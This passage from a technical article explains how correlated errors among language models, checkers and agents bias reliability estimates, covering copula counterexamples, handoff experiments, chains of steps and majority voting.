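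The bound covers the truth exactly when R − Gₙ ≤ R\*, or equivalently when Gₙ ≥ Δ. Multiplying both sides by √n gives √n × Gₙ ≥ √n × Δ. As n grows, the left side stays in a fixed range while the right side grows without limit, so coverage tends to zero. Bhardwaj and colleagues claim only this limit, because the assumption about the margin does not rule out a temporary rise in coverage before then.

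The sign of the gap matters because the bound is one-sided. If the model underestimates the true rate, then by the same argument the lower bound ends up below that rate almost every time, which is safe but lower than necessary. A two-sided interval fails whether the model's estimate is too high or too low.

The theorem is not specific to AI or even to dependence, and the paper describes the phenomenon as misspecification bias. The paper contributes a concrete example of a model that matches everything the tester measured and still gives the wrong answer.

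### Two distributions that agree on every pair

The fitted model in this example is a one-factor Gaussian copula. A copula describes how several variables depend on each other, separately from how each behaves alone. This one gives every component i a hidden score

Zᵢ = λF + √(1 − λ²) × εᵢ,

where F is a standard normal variable that all components share, and εᵢ is a standard normal variable of its own. One can think of F as the difficulty of the task. A component succeeds if its score falls below a threshold, set so that the success rate comes out right. Given F, the components are independent, and all their dependence comes from the single number λ.

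Bhardwaj and colleagues take three components that each succeed 60% of the time, with λ = 0.8. Any two succeed together 46.5% of the time, and all three 39.2%. Under independence, the figures would be 36% and 21.6%, so the copula accounts for a good deal of dependence. The counterexample is another distribution over the eight patterns of success and failure, with the same single and pairwise rates.

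| Components that succeed on a task | Gaussian copula | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 39.2% | 33.0% |
| Exactly two | 21.9% | 40.4% |
| Exactly one | 18.5% | 0% |
| None | 20.4% | 26.5% |

You can turn the first distribution into the second by hand if you move probability between patterns. The pattern in which all three components succeed and the three patterns with exactly one success each lose a small probability δ. The three patterns with exactly two successes and the pattern with none each gain δ. Among the patterns in which a given component succeeds, two gain δ and two lose it. Among those in which a given pair succeeds, one gains δ and one loses it. All single and pairwise rates therefore stay the same, while the all-success probability falls by δ. The shift must stop when the patterns with one success have no probability left, at δ = 0.0617, which is the gap between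 0.392 and 0.330. The paper finds this extreme case with a linear program, which a later section explains.

Bhardwaj and colleagues drew samples from each distribution, fitted the copula to the single and pairwise rates, and computed a 95% lower bound with 500 bootstrap resamples. They repeated this 200 times for each distribution and sample size. Samples from the copula were the control because the fitted model is correct for them.

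| Sample size | Coverage under the counterexample (Δ = 0.062) | Coverage in the control (Δ = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.36 | 0.95 |
| 500 | 0.07 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.96 |
| 2,000 | 0.01 | 0.94 |

The control shows that the fitting and the bootstrap work properly when the model is right. Coverage also falls about as steeply as the theory suggests. Scaling up from the first figure with the normal approximation gives roughly 12%, 1% and almost zero for the later ones. At 2,000, only 2 of 200 intervals contained the true rate, so coverage there could be as high as 3.6%.

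The failing model in this experiment is a copula that allows for dependence and fits the pairs perfectly, so the paper's overview is misleading when it describes the experiment as a test of coverage under an independence assumption. The experiment also doesn't show that fitted copulas usually fail, because the counterexample is the worst distribution compatible with the pairwise rates, and no real agents produced it. An earlier version of the paper reported that coverage collapsed in samples drawn from the Gaussian copula itself. Bhardwaj and colleagues now point out that this design could not show the effect, since the gap was zero, and that rerunning it gives the results in the control column.

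Real gaps may well be smaller. The same paper reports that four copies of one model all succeeded on 53.3% of 717 tasks. Among all distributions with the observed single and pairwise success rates, the probability that all four succeed ranges from 50.8% to 55.7%, so a model that fitted those rates exactly could have been off by at most 2.5 points. Since n\* depends on the square of the gap, an error of that size would still reduce coverage as much as the gap in the experiment did, but only with about six times as many tasks, if the estimates varied equally.

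### Two cases in which independence is not the problem

An interval can also narrow around the wrong value when every output is independent given its prompt. In 2026 the job-search company Indeed published simulations of a classifier that assigns one of four labels and is right 70% of the time. The intervals were meant to cover this single-output accuracy. One of the methods compared collected several outputs for each input, kept the most frequent label, breaking ties at random, and bootstrapped over the inputs.

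| Outputs per input | Coverage of the single-output accuracy, 200 inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 95.3% |
| 3 | 6.7% |
| 5 | 0.0% |

The majority label is more accurate than a single output. With two possible labels and a 70% chance of a correct answer on every input, at least two of three outputs are right with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 ≈ 78%. In the simulation with four labels, the figure is about 81%. With two outputs, the majority label is no more accurate than a single output, because breaking a tie at random amounts to picking one of them. With five outputs per input, coverage fell from 0.4% with 100 inputs to zero with 200 and 400.

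This gap grows with the number of outputs per input, whereas the gap in the checkers' example was fixed. If the tester in the running example reduced the ten outputs on each prompt to a majority verdict, the expected failure rate would be about 13% instead of 20%. With unlimited outputs it would be zero, because even the hard prompts fail only 40% of the time. The interval is still right for someone who plans to deploy the majority vote, and Indeed makes clear that the method fails only as an estimate for single outputs.

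The same problem arises when simulated survey answers are used to estimate how people would respond. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, consider a school that wants to know what share of its students would answer a new test question correctly. The school has a language model answer k times, each time in the role of a different student. As k grows, the interval narrows around the model's average. In their illustration, the true share is 0.4 and the model's is 0.6. For an ordinary interval, the formula for n\* gives a critical number of 23 simulated answers, and the school can easily generate more.

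Huang and colleagues respond by capping k and leaving the model's answers unchanged. They choose a k small enough to keep the interval wide enough to cover the human value. The method needs a set of similar questions that real people have already answered.

1. For each of these calibration questions, generate simulated answers and compute an interval from the first k of them, for every k up to some budget. The interval is the ordinary one, stretched by a fixed factor.
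2. For each k, find the share of questions on which the average human answer lies outside the interval.
3. Choose the largest k for which this share is at most half the permitted error rate, at that k and at every smaller one. For a 95% interval, the limit is 2.5%.

The limit is half of 5% because the human averages are also estimates. When an interval misses the true human value, the measured average is about equally likely to be above or below that value. In one of those cases, the average is even further from the interval than the true value is, so the test detects at least about half of the real misses.

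For yes-or-no questions, the chosen k also measures how much information the model's answers carry about the population. Huang and colleagues show that if the answers came from a hidden group of κ real people, the procedure would recover κ. A model with k = 50 therefore provides about as much information as 50 respondents, however many answers it generates. This resembles the effective sample size of a single prompt, which also has an upper limit.

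The resemblance arises because the method treats the model's error on a new question as another random draw. The error on any one question is fixed, and more simulation doesn't reveal it. But errors vary in size and direction across questions, and the calibration set shows how large they tend to be. The method's coverage is therefore an average over questions, and the guarantee depends on the new question being similar to the old ones. On a question where the model is badly off, the interval can still miss nearly every time.

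### Which data would expose the gap?

More data of the same kind will not reveal a misspecification gap. If the tester runs one checker on ten million outputs and the second on ten million others, the joint miss rate could still be anywhere from 0% to 10%. To estimate it, the tester needs to run both checkers on the same outputs and record each pair of results.

With paired results, the simplest estimate is the share of faulty outputs that both checkers miss, which needs no dependence model. At 400 faulty outputs, the expected count of joint misses is 7.6, and the half-width of the interval is about 1.3 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for the independence product. The direct interval is about three times as wide, but on average it is centred on the true rate. Bhardwaj and colleagues likewise recommend that anyone who has recorded outcomes from a complete system compute an exact binomial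 bound from them, without a dependence model.

Failing to find a correlation in paired data is not a good reason to multiply the rates. Detecting a correlation of 0.1 with 80% probability at the 5% level takes roughly 800 paired outputs, but the independence product's interval already misses the true rate half the time at around 85 outputs per checker. Between those sample sizes, a test will often find no significant correlation even though the correlation is large enough to make the interval miss the true rate at least half the time.

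The counterexample shows that single and pairwise success rates are not enough to estimate the true rate for three components. The complete patterns of success and failure would quickly reveal that the fitted copula is wrong. Under the copula, exactly one component succeeds on 18.5% of tasks, but under the counterexample this never happens. If the copula were right, the chance of seeing no such task among 20 would be under 2%. Every sample in the experiment contained the complete patterns, but the fitting procedure discarded them when it reduced the data to single and pairwise rates. Recording every component's outcome on every task requires no extra runs of the system.

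The tester can see the majority-label gap without new data by computing the single-output accuracy from the same outputs. For simulated surveys, only answers from people can reveal the gap.

Sometimes nobody can observe the joint event, for instance when two suppliers have each tested their own checker and neither will share its cases. Armstrong notes that in problems like these the analyst cannot learn the bias even from unlimited data, and so has to use outside knowledge to limit it and report the largest possible bias along with the standard error. If the tester can defend an error correlation between 0 and 0.2, the joint miss rate lies between 1.0% and 2.8%, before allowing for sampling error. More data will not narrow that range, and whether 0.2 is a reasonable upper limit depends on how strongly the errors of real models are correlated.

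## How strongly are the errors of AI models correlated?

Measured correlations are often far above 0.2, the upper limit in the two-checker example. When language models judged the same item ten times, the intraclass correlation was typically around 0.7. In an experiment with pairs of AI agents, the correlation between their failures was 0.92 when both ran the same model and about 0.8 when they ran different ones. At 0.8, two checkers that each miss 10% of faults would both miss about 8%, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. However, these figures come from a few tasks, and some depend heavily on how the researchers grouped the data or which statistic they chose.

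### Repeated outputs of one model

To estimate ρ, a tester needs at least two outputs per prompt and has to separate real differences between prompts from chance variation. In the running example, the observed rates of the 100 prompts have an expected variance of 0.04 + 0.12/10 = 0.052, of which only 0.04 comes from real differences in Θ. Dividing 0.052 by 0.16, the variance of a single output, would give an estimate of 0.33 for ρ instead of the correct 0.25.

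The usual correction uses two mean squares. The between-prompt mean square, B, is m times the sample variance of the prompts' failure rates. The within-prompt mean square, W, is the average sample variance of the outputs on a single prompt. The estimate is

ρ̂ = (B − W)/(B + (m − 1)W).

In the example, B is about 10 × 0.052 = 0.52 and W is about 0.12, so ρ̂ ≈ 0.40/1.60 = 0.25. If the rates differ only by chance, B and W are equal on average and the estimate is close to zero.

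Indeed applied this method to mathematics and biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Five small models answered each question five times when told to reason step by step and five times when told to give only the answer. The outcome was the difference in correctness between the two instructions. The estimates of ρ ranged from about 0 to 0.89.

The highest ρ was for Gemma 3 12B in mathematics, where step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy from 31% to 73%, mostly on the same questions in every run. Qwen 3 8B scored around 90% under both instructions, and the few differences between them changed from run to run, so its ρ was 0.02 in mathematics and zero in biology. The temperature was zero throughout, but the outputs of hosted models can still vary between runs because of hardware, batching and routing between providers.

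The estimates predicted well how much repeated runs would help. With ρ = 0.89, five runs were predicted to narrow an interval by 5% compared with one run, and the actual reduction was 3%. For Qwen 3 8B in mathematics, the predicted and actual reductions were both 54%.

However, a model's failures can be strongly correlated even when ρ for the difference is low. For example, if Qwen 3 8B gets a question wrong in every run under both instructions, the difference is always zero.

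*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* measured the correlation of verdicts. Seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters judged whether a response to a reasoning question agreed with a reference answer. Each gave ten verdicts per item at a temperature of 0.7. On the easier part of the benchmark, ρ was between 0.50 and 0.93 for every model and prompt. Including the harder part widens the range to roughly 0.32 to 0.96.

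Correlation did not consistently rise or fall with model size. With the benchmark's standard prompt, the two highest values came from models with 1 billion and 26 billion parameters. Adjusting for the models' own difficulty ratings removed at most 35% of the excess variance, and less than 15% for four of the six models with usable data. These results come from 250 items and one type of task, so the exact values may not apply elsewhere.

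### What happens when groups with different rates are pooled?

The same study computed ρ separately for correct and incorrect responses. Combining the two groups makes a fairly accurate judge's errors look correlated even when they are independent, because the judge accepts correct responses more often than incorrect ones. Suppose a judge accepts every correct response with probability 90% and every incorrect one with probability 10%, and half of the responses are correct. Within each group, repeated verdicts are independent, so ρ is zero. In the combined data, the average acceptance rate is 50%, and differences in acceptance rate between items account for 0.16 of the total variance of 0.25. The estimated ρ is therefore 0.64, which implies a design effect of 6.8 for ten verdicts per item.

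This happened with the real data too. When the study pooled correct and incorrect responses, the two models that reason by default seemed to have much more strongly correlated verdicts than the others. The difference disappeared when the study analyzed the two kinds of response separately.

*Who Gets Named* had the same problem when it compared English and Lithuanian prompts about professionals in Vilnius. The design effect was 3.83 within each language and 5.35 with the languages pooled. English prompts produced a name from the study's list of professionals 20.8% of the time, and Lithuanian prompts 3.3%. Pooling treats this gap, which the comparison is meant to test, as random variation between prompts. Using the pooled design effect would have made the standard error 18% larger and raised the p-value from 0.008 to about 0.024. Pooling inflates the standard error more when the true difference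 between the groups is larger.

Pooling is correct for the overall rate in a mixed population, unless the study fixes the mix, as in some of Qiu's tests. A fixed mix probably makes some of the design effects in the study's comparisons between countries too large. The design effect was 2.31 for Poland and 8.86 for the Baltic states. In the Baltic states, answers named an individual 56% of the time for estate agents, 40% for car dealers and 1.5% for insurance brokers. These differences alone would produce a design effect of about 5.5, but every country had the three professions in equal numbers, so repeating the study would not change the mix.

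### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Different models often choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used data from two public leaderboards on which each model had answered more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. For every pair of models, the study took the questions that both got wrong and calculated how often they chose the same wrong option. It ignored correct answers because two accurate models agree on most questions simply by being right.

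When two of the 71 models on the Helm leaderboard both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. Two models on Helm, one from Google and one from the company Writer, chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

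More accurate models are more likely to give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. In the regression for Helm, two models of average accuracy from different companies agree on about 60% of the questions they both get wrong. If both are one standard deviation more accurate, the figure rises to about 74%, while sharing a company adds only 2 points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the same increase in accuracy adds 5 points, less than sharing a company (7) or an architecture (8). So a tester who picks the best model from each of several companies may get less variety than expected.

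Some of this agreement may come from the questions. Accurate models make most of their errors on hard questions, where one wrong option may be more tempting than the others or the answer key may be wrong. On such questions, random choice among the wrong options understates how much agreement to expect. Agreement on shared errors also doesn't measure how often models err together. Two models could both fail on only ten questions and still choose the same wrong option on all ten.

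When one model grades another, it matters whether they choose the same wrong option. Kim and colleagues used each of several models as a judge, treating its answers as the answer key. If the tested model made the same mistake as the judge, the answer counted as correct. As a result, each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company or family. A failure rate measured this way has a misspecification gap.

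Kim and colleagues also simulated firms that rank the same job applicants and interview the top quarter. With 20 firms and independent rankings, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none. Shared error explains only part of this difference, since a poorly suited applicant should rank low at every firm.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, correct for tempting wrong answers. In their study, 38 models answered the questions of ten benchmarks five times each. For each pair of models, they considered all pairings of answers in which at least one was wrong, and calculated the share in which both gave the same wrong answer. If the models err independently with probabilities pᵢ and pⱼ, the expected share is

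pᵢpⱼ/(pᵢ + pⱼ − pᵢpⱼ) × h.

The fraction is the chance that both are wrong, given that at least one is. The factor h is the rate at which wrong answers from the other 36 models match on the same question. The statistic κ is the excess over the expected share, divided by the largest possible excess.

Suppose two models are each wrong 40% of the time and h is one half. The expected share is then 12.5%, and a κ of 0.14 corresponds to an actual share of about 25%. In the study, κ averaged about 0.14 both for models whose answers to open-ended prompts were most similar in meaning and for those whose answers were least similar. A measure based on how well a program can compress two models' texts together predicted shared errors better. On that measure, κ fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the least similar, which is still above chance.

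The 38 models form 703 pairs, but each model appears in 37 of them, so one unusual model affects 37 data points. Tieman and Markou therefore resample models rather than pairs. They draw 38 models with replacement, form all pairs of draws except those that match a model with itself, and recompute the result. They repeat this 2,000 times. With the resulting confidence intervals, the link between compression distance and shared errors was clearly different from zero on only four of the ten benchmarks, although the estimate had the same sign on all ten.

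Kim and colleagues report standard errors as small as 0.001 for Helm, where 71 models form 2,485 pairs. Values this small suggest that the calculation treated the pairs as independent, which would make the standard errors too small. This hardly matters for the average agreement of 60%, which is far above a third, but smaller effects, such as the 2 points for sharing a company, are less certain than they look.

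### What changes when the second agent runs another model?

Leaderboards show which models fail together, but not what happens when someone replaces a model in a working system. After registering their hypotheses, Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this on 18,000 tasks. In each task, one agent handed its work to another. Fixed rules in code checked each agent's work, and a single breach of a mandatory requirement counted as a failure. No model took part in the scoring, so a model grader's errors couldn't create a correlation.

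Each of the three conditions had 6,000 missions. In the first, both agents ran Mistral Small 24B. In the second, one agent instead ran Ministral 8B, a smaller model from the same vendor. In the third, one agent ran a model from a different vendor.

| | Same model | Same vendor | Different vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents failed | 2,177 | 2,289 | 1,987 |
| Only the first failed | 189 | 66 | 289 |
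| Only the second failed | 52 | 757 | 225 |
| Neither failed | 3,582 | 2,888 | 3,499 |
| Jaccard overlap | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| φ | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Odds ratio | 784 | 131 | 107 |

The Jaccard overlap is the number of missions on which both agents failed, divided by the number on which at least one did. φ is the ordinary correlation between the two agents' failures. The odds ratio is the odds that the second agent fails when the first fails, divided by the odds that it fails when the first succeeds.

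When both agents were copies of one model, the first failed on 39.4% of missions and the second on 37.2%. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on 14.6% of missions, but both failed on 36.3%. Both failed on 90% of the 2,418 missions where at least one failed. When the first agent succeeded, the second failed only 1.4% of the time.

Changing the model weakened the association considerably, but most of it remained. With a different vendor, co-failure was still 33.1%, compared with 14.0% under independence. Errors can also be correlated between entirely different kinds of components. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite a study by McDonnell and colleagues in which agents built on different classical machine-learning methods made joint errors 3.5 times as often as they would if their errors were independent.

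The experiment had two smaller arms in which agents worked on the same mission without seeing each other's output. One used three workers and required two to succeed, and the other used two parallel branches. The next table shows the odds ratio in the first condition of each comparison divided by the odds ratio in the second, with 95% intervals.

| Arrangement | Same model vs same vendor | Same model vs different vendor | Same vendor vs different vendor |
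|---|---|---|---|
| Handoff | 6.0 (4.0–9.0) | 7.4 (5.3–10.6) | 1.2 (0.9–1.7) |
| Two of three workers | 3.4 (1.8–6.2) | 5.6 (3.4–9.7) | 1.6 (1.0–3.1) |
| Two parallel branches | 5.2 (3.2–8.5) | 8.4 (5.5–13.6) | 1.6 (1.0–2.6) |

Sharing a model clearly strengthened the association in all three arrangements. Bhardwaj and colleagues also predicted that using a different vendor would weaken it further, but they report that this failed to replicate. All three estimates in the last column are still above 1, and the interval for parallel branches narrowly excludes 1 before rounding. A modest vendor effect therefore remains possible and would be consistent with the small company effects on the leaderboards.

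Two of the three workers served as a control because they ran Mistral Small in every condition, and only the third worker's model changed. If something else had differed between conditions, such as the mix of missions or the time of day, the association between the two unchanged workers should have changed too. It did not differ significantly in any of 15 comparisons.

This pair also gives an idea of how much the handoff adds to the correlation. In a handoff, a failure by the first agent spoils the second agent's input, so both can fail without sharing any weakness. The unchanged workers could not affect each other, and their odds ratios were about 160 to 205, compared with 784 in the handoff. Passing errors on may explain part of the difference, though Bhardwaj and colleagues don't claim to have separated its effect from that of shared weaknesses. The overlap for the unchanged pair was still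 83% to 85%.

A more serious limit is that each condition tests only one combination of models, so its 6,000 missions form a single cluster when used as evidence about models in general. Changing the model also changes the level of ability. Ministral 8B failed on 51% of missions and its partner on 39%, so the same-vendor condition differs from the others in more than the vendor. The results come from one preprint, and other groups would need to repeat the experiment with more models to estimate the general effect of sharing a model.

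### Why do φ and Jaccard overlap depend on the failure rates?

The same-vendor pair was less correlated than the different-vendor pair by Jaccard overlap and φ, but slightly more correlated by the odds ratio. The order reverses because Ministral has a higher failure rate than its partner. If one agent fails on 39% of missions and the other on 51%, both can fail on at most 39%, so their Jaccard overlap can't exceed 0.39/0.51 ≈ 0.76, which is below the different-vendor pair's 0.79. Jaccard overlap counts Ministral's additional failures as disagreement, even if Ministral also fails every time its partner does.

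φ has a similar ceiling. For failure rates p and q, with p the smaller, its largest possible value is

√[p(1 − q)/(q(1 − p))].

The ceiling for the same-vendor pair is 0.79, and the measured value was 0.75. When two models differ widely in ability, the ceiling can be very low. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions, and accuracy ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%. Even if the weakest model missed every question that the best one missed, their overlap would be only 0.22 and φ 0.38.

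The odds ratio has no such ceiling. Suppose the first agent failed three times as often, but the second agent's failure rate stayed the same both when the first failed and when it succeeded. The counts for "both failed" and "only the first failed" would both triple, and the factor of three would cancel in the ratio. For this reason, Bhardwaj and colleagues base their main comparison on the odds ratio.

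But a change in ability does not always alter the counts in this way. Suppose two models' failures depend on hidden scores with a correlation of 0.5, as in the copula from the previous section. The odds ratio is 4 if each model fails half of the time and about 5.9 if each fails 10% of the time, while φ falls from 0.33 to 0.25. Using the odds ratio therefore reduces the influence of ability on the comparison but does not remove it.

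The odds ratio is also unstable when failures are rare. In a further handoff test, the first agent ran Grok 4.5 and failed on 1.7% of 1,901 missions, while the second failed on 5.9%. The overlap was 0.29, but the odds ratio was about 1,490, higher than in any of the main conditions. The published rates imply that both agents failed on 33 missions, the second alone failed on 80, and the first never failed alone. That zero count makes the unadjusted odds ratio infinite. The reported value matches the result of adding one half to every count, a common correction.

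The bootstrap interval for this odds ratio, from about 990 to 2,200, is misleadingly narrow. The data contain no missions on which only the first agent failed, and resampling can't produce one. A single such mission would have lowered the odds ratio to about 500, well below the interval. In a similar test with a model from Meta, 1,365 of 2,000 runs gave no usable output, and the first agent failed on only one of the rest. Neither test is strong evidence that the main result holds for other models.

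Jaccard overlap is the easiest statistic to interpret for someone adding a second agent as a backup, because it is the share of missions failed by at least one agent that both agents failed. The odds ratio is better for comparing pairs of models with different failure rates, as long as none of the four counts is close to zero. Agreement on the wrong answer matters for grading and majority votes.

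To calculate a joint failure rate, a tester needs φ, as in the example of the two checkers. For unequal failure rates, the formula becomes

P(both fail) = pq + φ√[p(1 − p)q(1 − q)].

This works only if φ comes from components with similar failure rates. Suppose a tester has two checkers that miss 10% and 2% of faults and borrows the φ of 0.82 from the different-vendor condition. The formula gives a joint miss rate of 3.6%, which is impossible because one of the checkers misses only 2% of faults.

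## Does assuming independence make a combined system look too safe or too risky?

It depends on how many components must succeed. A series system succeeds only if every component does. A redundant system succeeds if enough of them do, and a main agent with a backup needs only one. If the components tend to fail together, multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent makes a two-part series system look riskier than it is and a redundant pair look safer than it is.

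### One covariance, two opposite errors

Let S₁ and S₂ equal 1 when a component succeeds and 0 when it fails, and let s₁ and s₂ be the success rates. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. The average of S₁S₂ is the probability that both components succeed, so

P(both succeed) = s₁s₂ + Cov(S₁, S₂).

For failures, replace each S by 1 − S. This reverses the sign of the covariance twice and so leaves it unchanged, which gives

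P(both fail) = (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) + Cov(S₁, S₂).

A positive covariance therefore raises the probability that both components fail and the probability that both work by the same amount, compared with independence. The probability that exactly one fails drops by the sum of these two increases.

In the same-model condition of the handoff experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues, the two agents succeeded on 60.6% and 62.9% of the 6,000 missions. If their outcomes were independent, both would have succeeded on about 38.1% of missions, but both succeeded on 3,582, or 59.7%. The 21.6-point gap is the covariance between their outcomes. Assuming independence underestimates joint failure by the same amount, giving 14.6% when both agents actually failed on 36.3% of missions.

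The table gives success rates for all three conditions, first for the pair as a series system and then as if the second agent had been a backup for the first.

| Pair | Series, predicted | Series, actual | Redundant, predicted | Redundant, from the counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 38% | 60% | 85% | 64% |
| Same vendor | 30% | 48% | 80% | 62% |
| Different vendor | 39% | 58% | 86% | 67% |

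The last column is hypothetical, because a real backup would start from the original task rather than from the first agent's output.

In the same-model condition, the better agent alone succeeds on 62.9% of missions. If failures were independent, adding the second agent would raise the success rate to 85.4%. The counts give only 63.7%, because the second agent succeeded on just 52 of the missions that the better one failed. With a model from a different vendor, the gain is 3.8 points, about four times as much but still far below the 22.9 predicted under independence.

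Bhardwaj and colleagues mislabel the series case in one of their registered hypotheses. They call the independence product "anti-conservative" because the observed success rate of the series system should exceed it. An anti-conservative estimate would be too high, but this one is too low. The text after their Proposition 4.1, which contains the covariance identity, correctly describes the product as "genuinely conservative" for series systems. Only the label is wrong, since the observed rate of 59.7% did exceed the product of 38.1%. A conservative error still matters, because a team could reject a pipeline that meets its target.

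With three or more components, the series product can be too high even when every pair is positively correlated. Suppose three components each succeed on half of tasks, and any two succeed together on 26%, compared with 25% under independence. All three might still succeed together on only 2% of tasks, while the product is 12.5%. This happens if each of the three patterns with exactly two successes has probability 24%, and all three components fail on the remaining 26% of tasks. The general version of Proposition 4.1 instead requires a positive covariance between a component's success and the joint success of the components after it. This condition holds when a shared difficulty raises every component's failure rate together, which is probably the usual case for language models, but pairwise data cannot confirm the condition.

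### Chains of steps

An agent that works through a task step by step is a series system whose components run in order. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company Lyzr, gives the familiar warning that if each step succeeds 99% of the time and errors are independent, all steps in a 100-step task succeed only 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 36.6% of the time.

The same average of 99% can come from a mixture of tasks. Suppose every step is certain to succeed on half of the tasks, and each step succeeds 98% of the time on the other half. Tasks in the first group always finish and tasks in the second finish 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13% of the time, so the overall success rate is about 57%.

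Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give the product that is exact whatever the dependence:

R = P(step 1 succeeds) × P(step 2 succeeds | step 1 did) × … × P(last step succeeds | all earlier steps did).

In the mixture, the factor rises from 99.0% at the first step to 99.8% by step 100, because most of the difficult tasks have already failed by then. The formula assumes that a single failed step fails the whole task, so it doesn't apply to an agent that notices and repairs its mistakes.

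To use this product, a tester has to measure each step only on runs where every earlier step succeeded. In the same-model handoff, the second agent succeeded on 98.6% of the missions where the first had succeeded, and multiplying this by the first agent's 60.6% success rate gives the observed 59.7%. Testing the second agent on hand-corrected inputs for every mission might not give 98.6%, because that test would include the hard missions on which the first agent fails. The number of usable runs also shrinks along the chain.

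The difference between the conditional rate and the ordinary one follows from the covariance identity. Let s_k be the overall success rate of step k, and let R_{k−1} be the probability that all earlier steps succeed. Treat the earlier steps as a single component, and let ρ_k be the correlation between its success and the success of step k. Dividing the covariance by R_{k−1} shows that the conditional rate exceeds s_k by

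ρ_k × √[s_k(1 − s_k)] × √[(1 − R_{k−1})/R_{k−1}].

For the same-model pair, with ρ₂ = 0.92, this comes to 35.7 points, the difference between 62.9% and 98.6%. The last factor is 1/3 when 90% of runs have survived so far and 1 when half have, so a weak correlation matters more as the chain gets longer. For 20 steps that each succeed 95% of the time, assuming independence gives a success rate of 36%, but the true rate is 42% if every ρ_k is 0.05.

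The error can go the other way if the correlation is negative. In an example from Lin and colleagues, a fair coin decides the outcome of two steps. Each step succeeds half of the time, so assuming independence gives a 25% chance that both succeed. The true rate is 50% if both steps succeed on heads, and zero if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails.

Lin and colleagues also looked for this dependence in real agents. In ALFWorld, a simulated household that an agent controls through text commands, each step correlated positively with the steps before it for both models tested. The independence product understated the success rate at every length beyond a few steps. In chains of linked questions, they found a positive correlation in only one of four conditions, and its confidence interval barely excluded zero. Dependence between steps therefore seems real when later steps build directly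 on earlier ones, but there are few measurements.

Some systems estimate the chance of finishing a task by multiplying the confidence that the agent states at each step. Positive dependence between steps pushes the true success rate above this product, so it can't explain a product far above the actual success rate. In that case, as Lin and colleagues point out, the stated confidences need checking.

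### Votes

A system can also run several copies and keep the majority answer. Three votes give a wrong majority if two or three of them are wrong. On a prompt with latent failure rate Θ, this has probability

3Θ²(1 − Θ) + Θ³ = 3Θ² − 2Θ³.

Averaging over prompts gives 3E[Θ²] − 2E[Θ³]. The average of Θ² is p² + ρp(1 − p), where p is the failure rate and ρ is the intraclass correlation. With p = 10% and ρ = 0.3, this average is 0.037.

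The average of Θ³ depends on the shape of the distribution. A common choice is the beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Here α = p(1/ρ − 1) ≈ 0.233 and β = (1 − p)(1/ρ − 1) = 2.1. For this distribution

E[Θ³] = E[Θ²] × (α + 2)/(α + β + 2) ≈ 0.0191,

and the majority fails 3 × 0.037 − 2 × 0.0191 ≈ 7.3% of the time. Under independence it would fail 2.8% of the time.

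The next table extends this to more votes. Its last column uses a different population with the same p and ρ, in which 27% of the prompts fail 37% of the time and the rest never fail.

| Votes | Independent errors | Beta distribution, ρ = 0.3 | Two groups of prompts, ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 7.3% | 8.4% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 6.4% | 7.2% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 5.4% | 5.0% |
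| Unlimited | 0% | 4.5% | 0% |

As the number of votes on one prompt grows, the share of wrong votes approaches Θ, so the majority ends up wrong if Θ is above one half and right if it is below. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) uses this to show that the failure rate of a majority vote converges to P(Θ > 1/2), as long as no prompt has Θ exactly equal to one half. For the beta distribution in the table, this limit is 4.5%. In the two-group population, no prompt fails more than half of the time, so voting eventually removes every error. Both populations have the same single-vote failure rate and the same correlation, but the two-group population has a higher majority-vote failure rate with three votes and a slightly lower one with eleven.

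Under the beta distribution, no number of votes brings the failure rate below 4.5%, because prompts with a failure rate below 1/2 are more common than prompts with the complementary rate. For example, more prompts have a rate near 20% than near 80%. At any odd number of votes, wrong majorities on the easier prompts are therefore more common than right majorities on the harder ones. In other populations, the failure rate can approach P(Θ > 1/2), the share of prompts that fail more than half the time, from below, and voting then increases failures. If 10% of prompts fail 60% of the time and the rest never fail, a single output fails 6% of the time, a majority vote of three fails 6.5% of the time, and the failure rate approaches 10% as the number of votes grows.

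The limit depends on how many prompts have Θ above one half, so an approximation that gets this tail wrong is of little use. Bay and Yearick suggest treating Θ as normally distributed, which would put the limit at 0.7% in the beta example instead of 4.5%.

The one-half threshold applies when there are two possible answers, such as pass and fail. With more possible answers, the correct one can win with less than half of the votes if the wrong votes are split among several answers. Bay and Yearick show the size of this effect using published answers from Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model that attempted each of 500 competition mathematics problems 256 times. The model was right more than half of the time on only 20% of the problems, but its most common answer was correct on 45%, and at least one attempt was correct on 88%. Voting came close to the 45% after about 64 attempts, and further votes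 added little because they only make the most common answer win more reliably, whether or not it is right.

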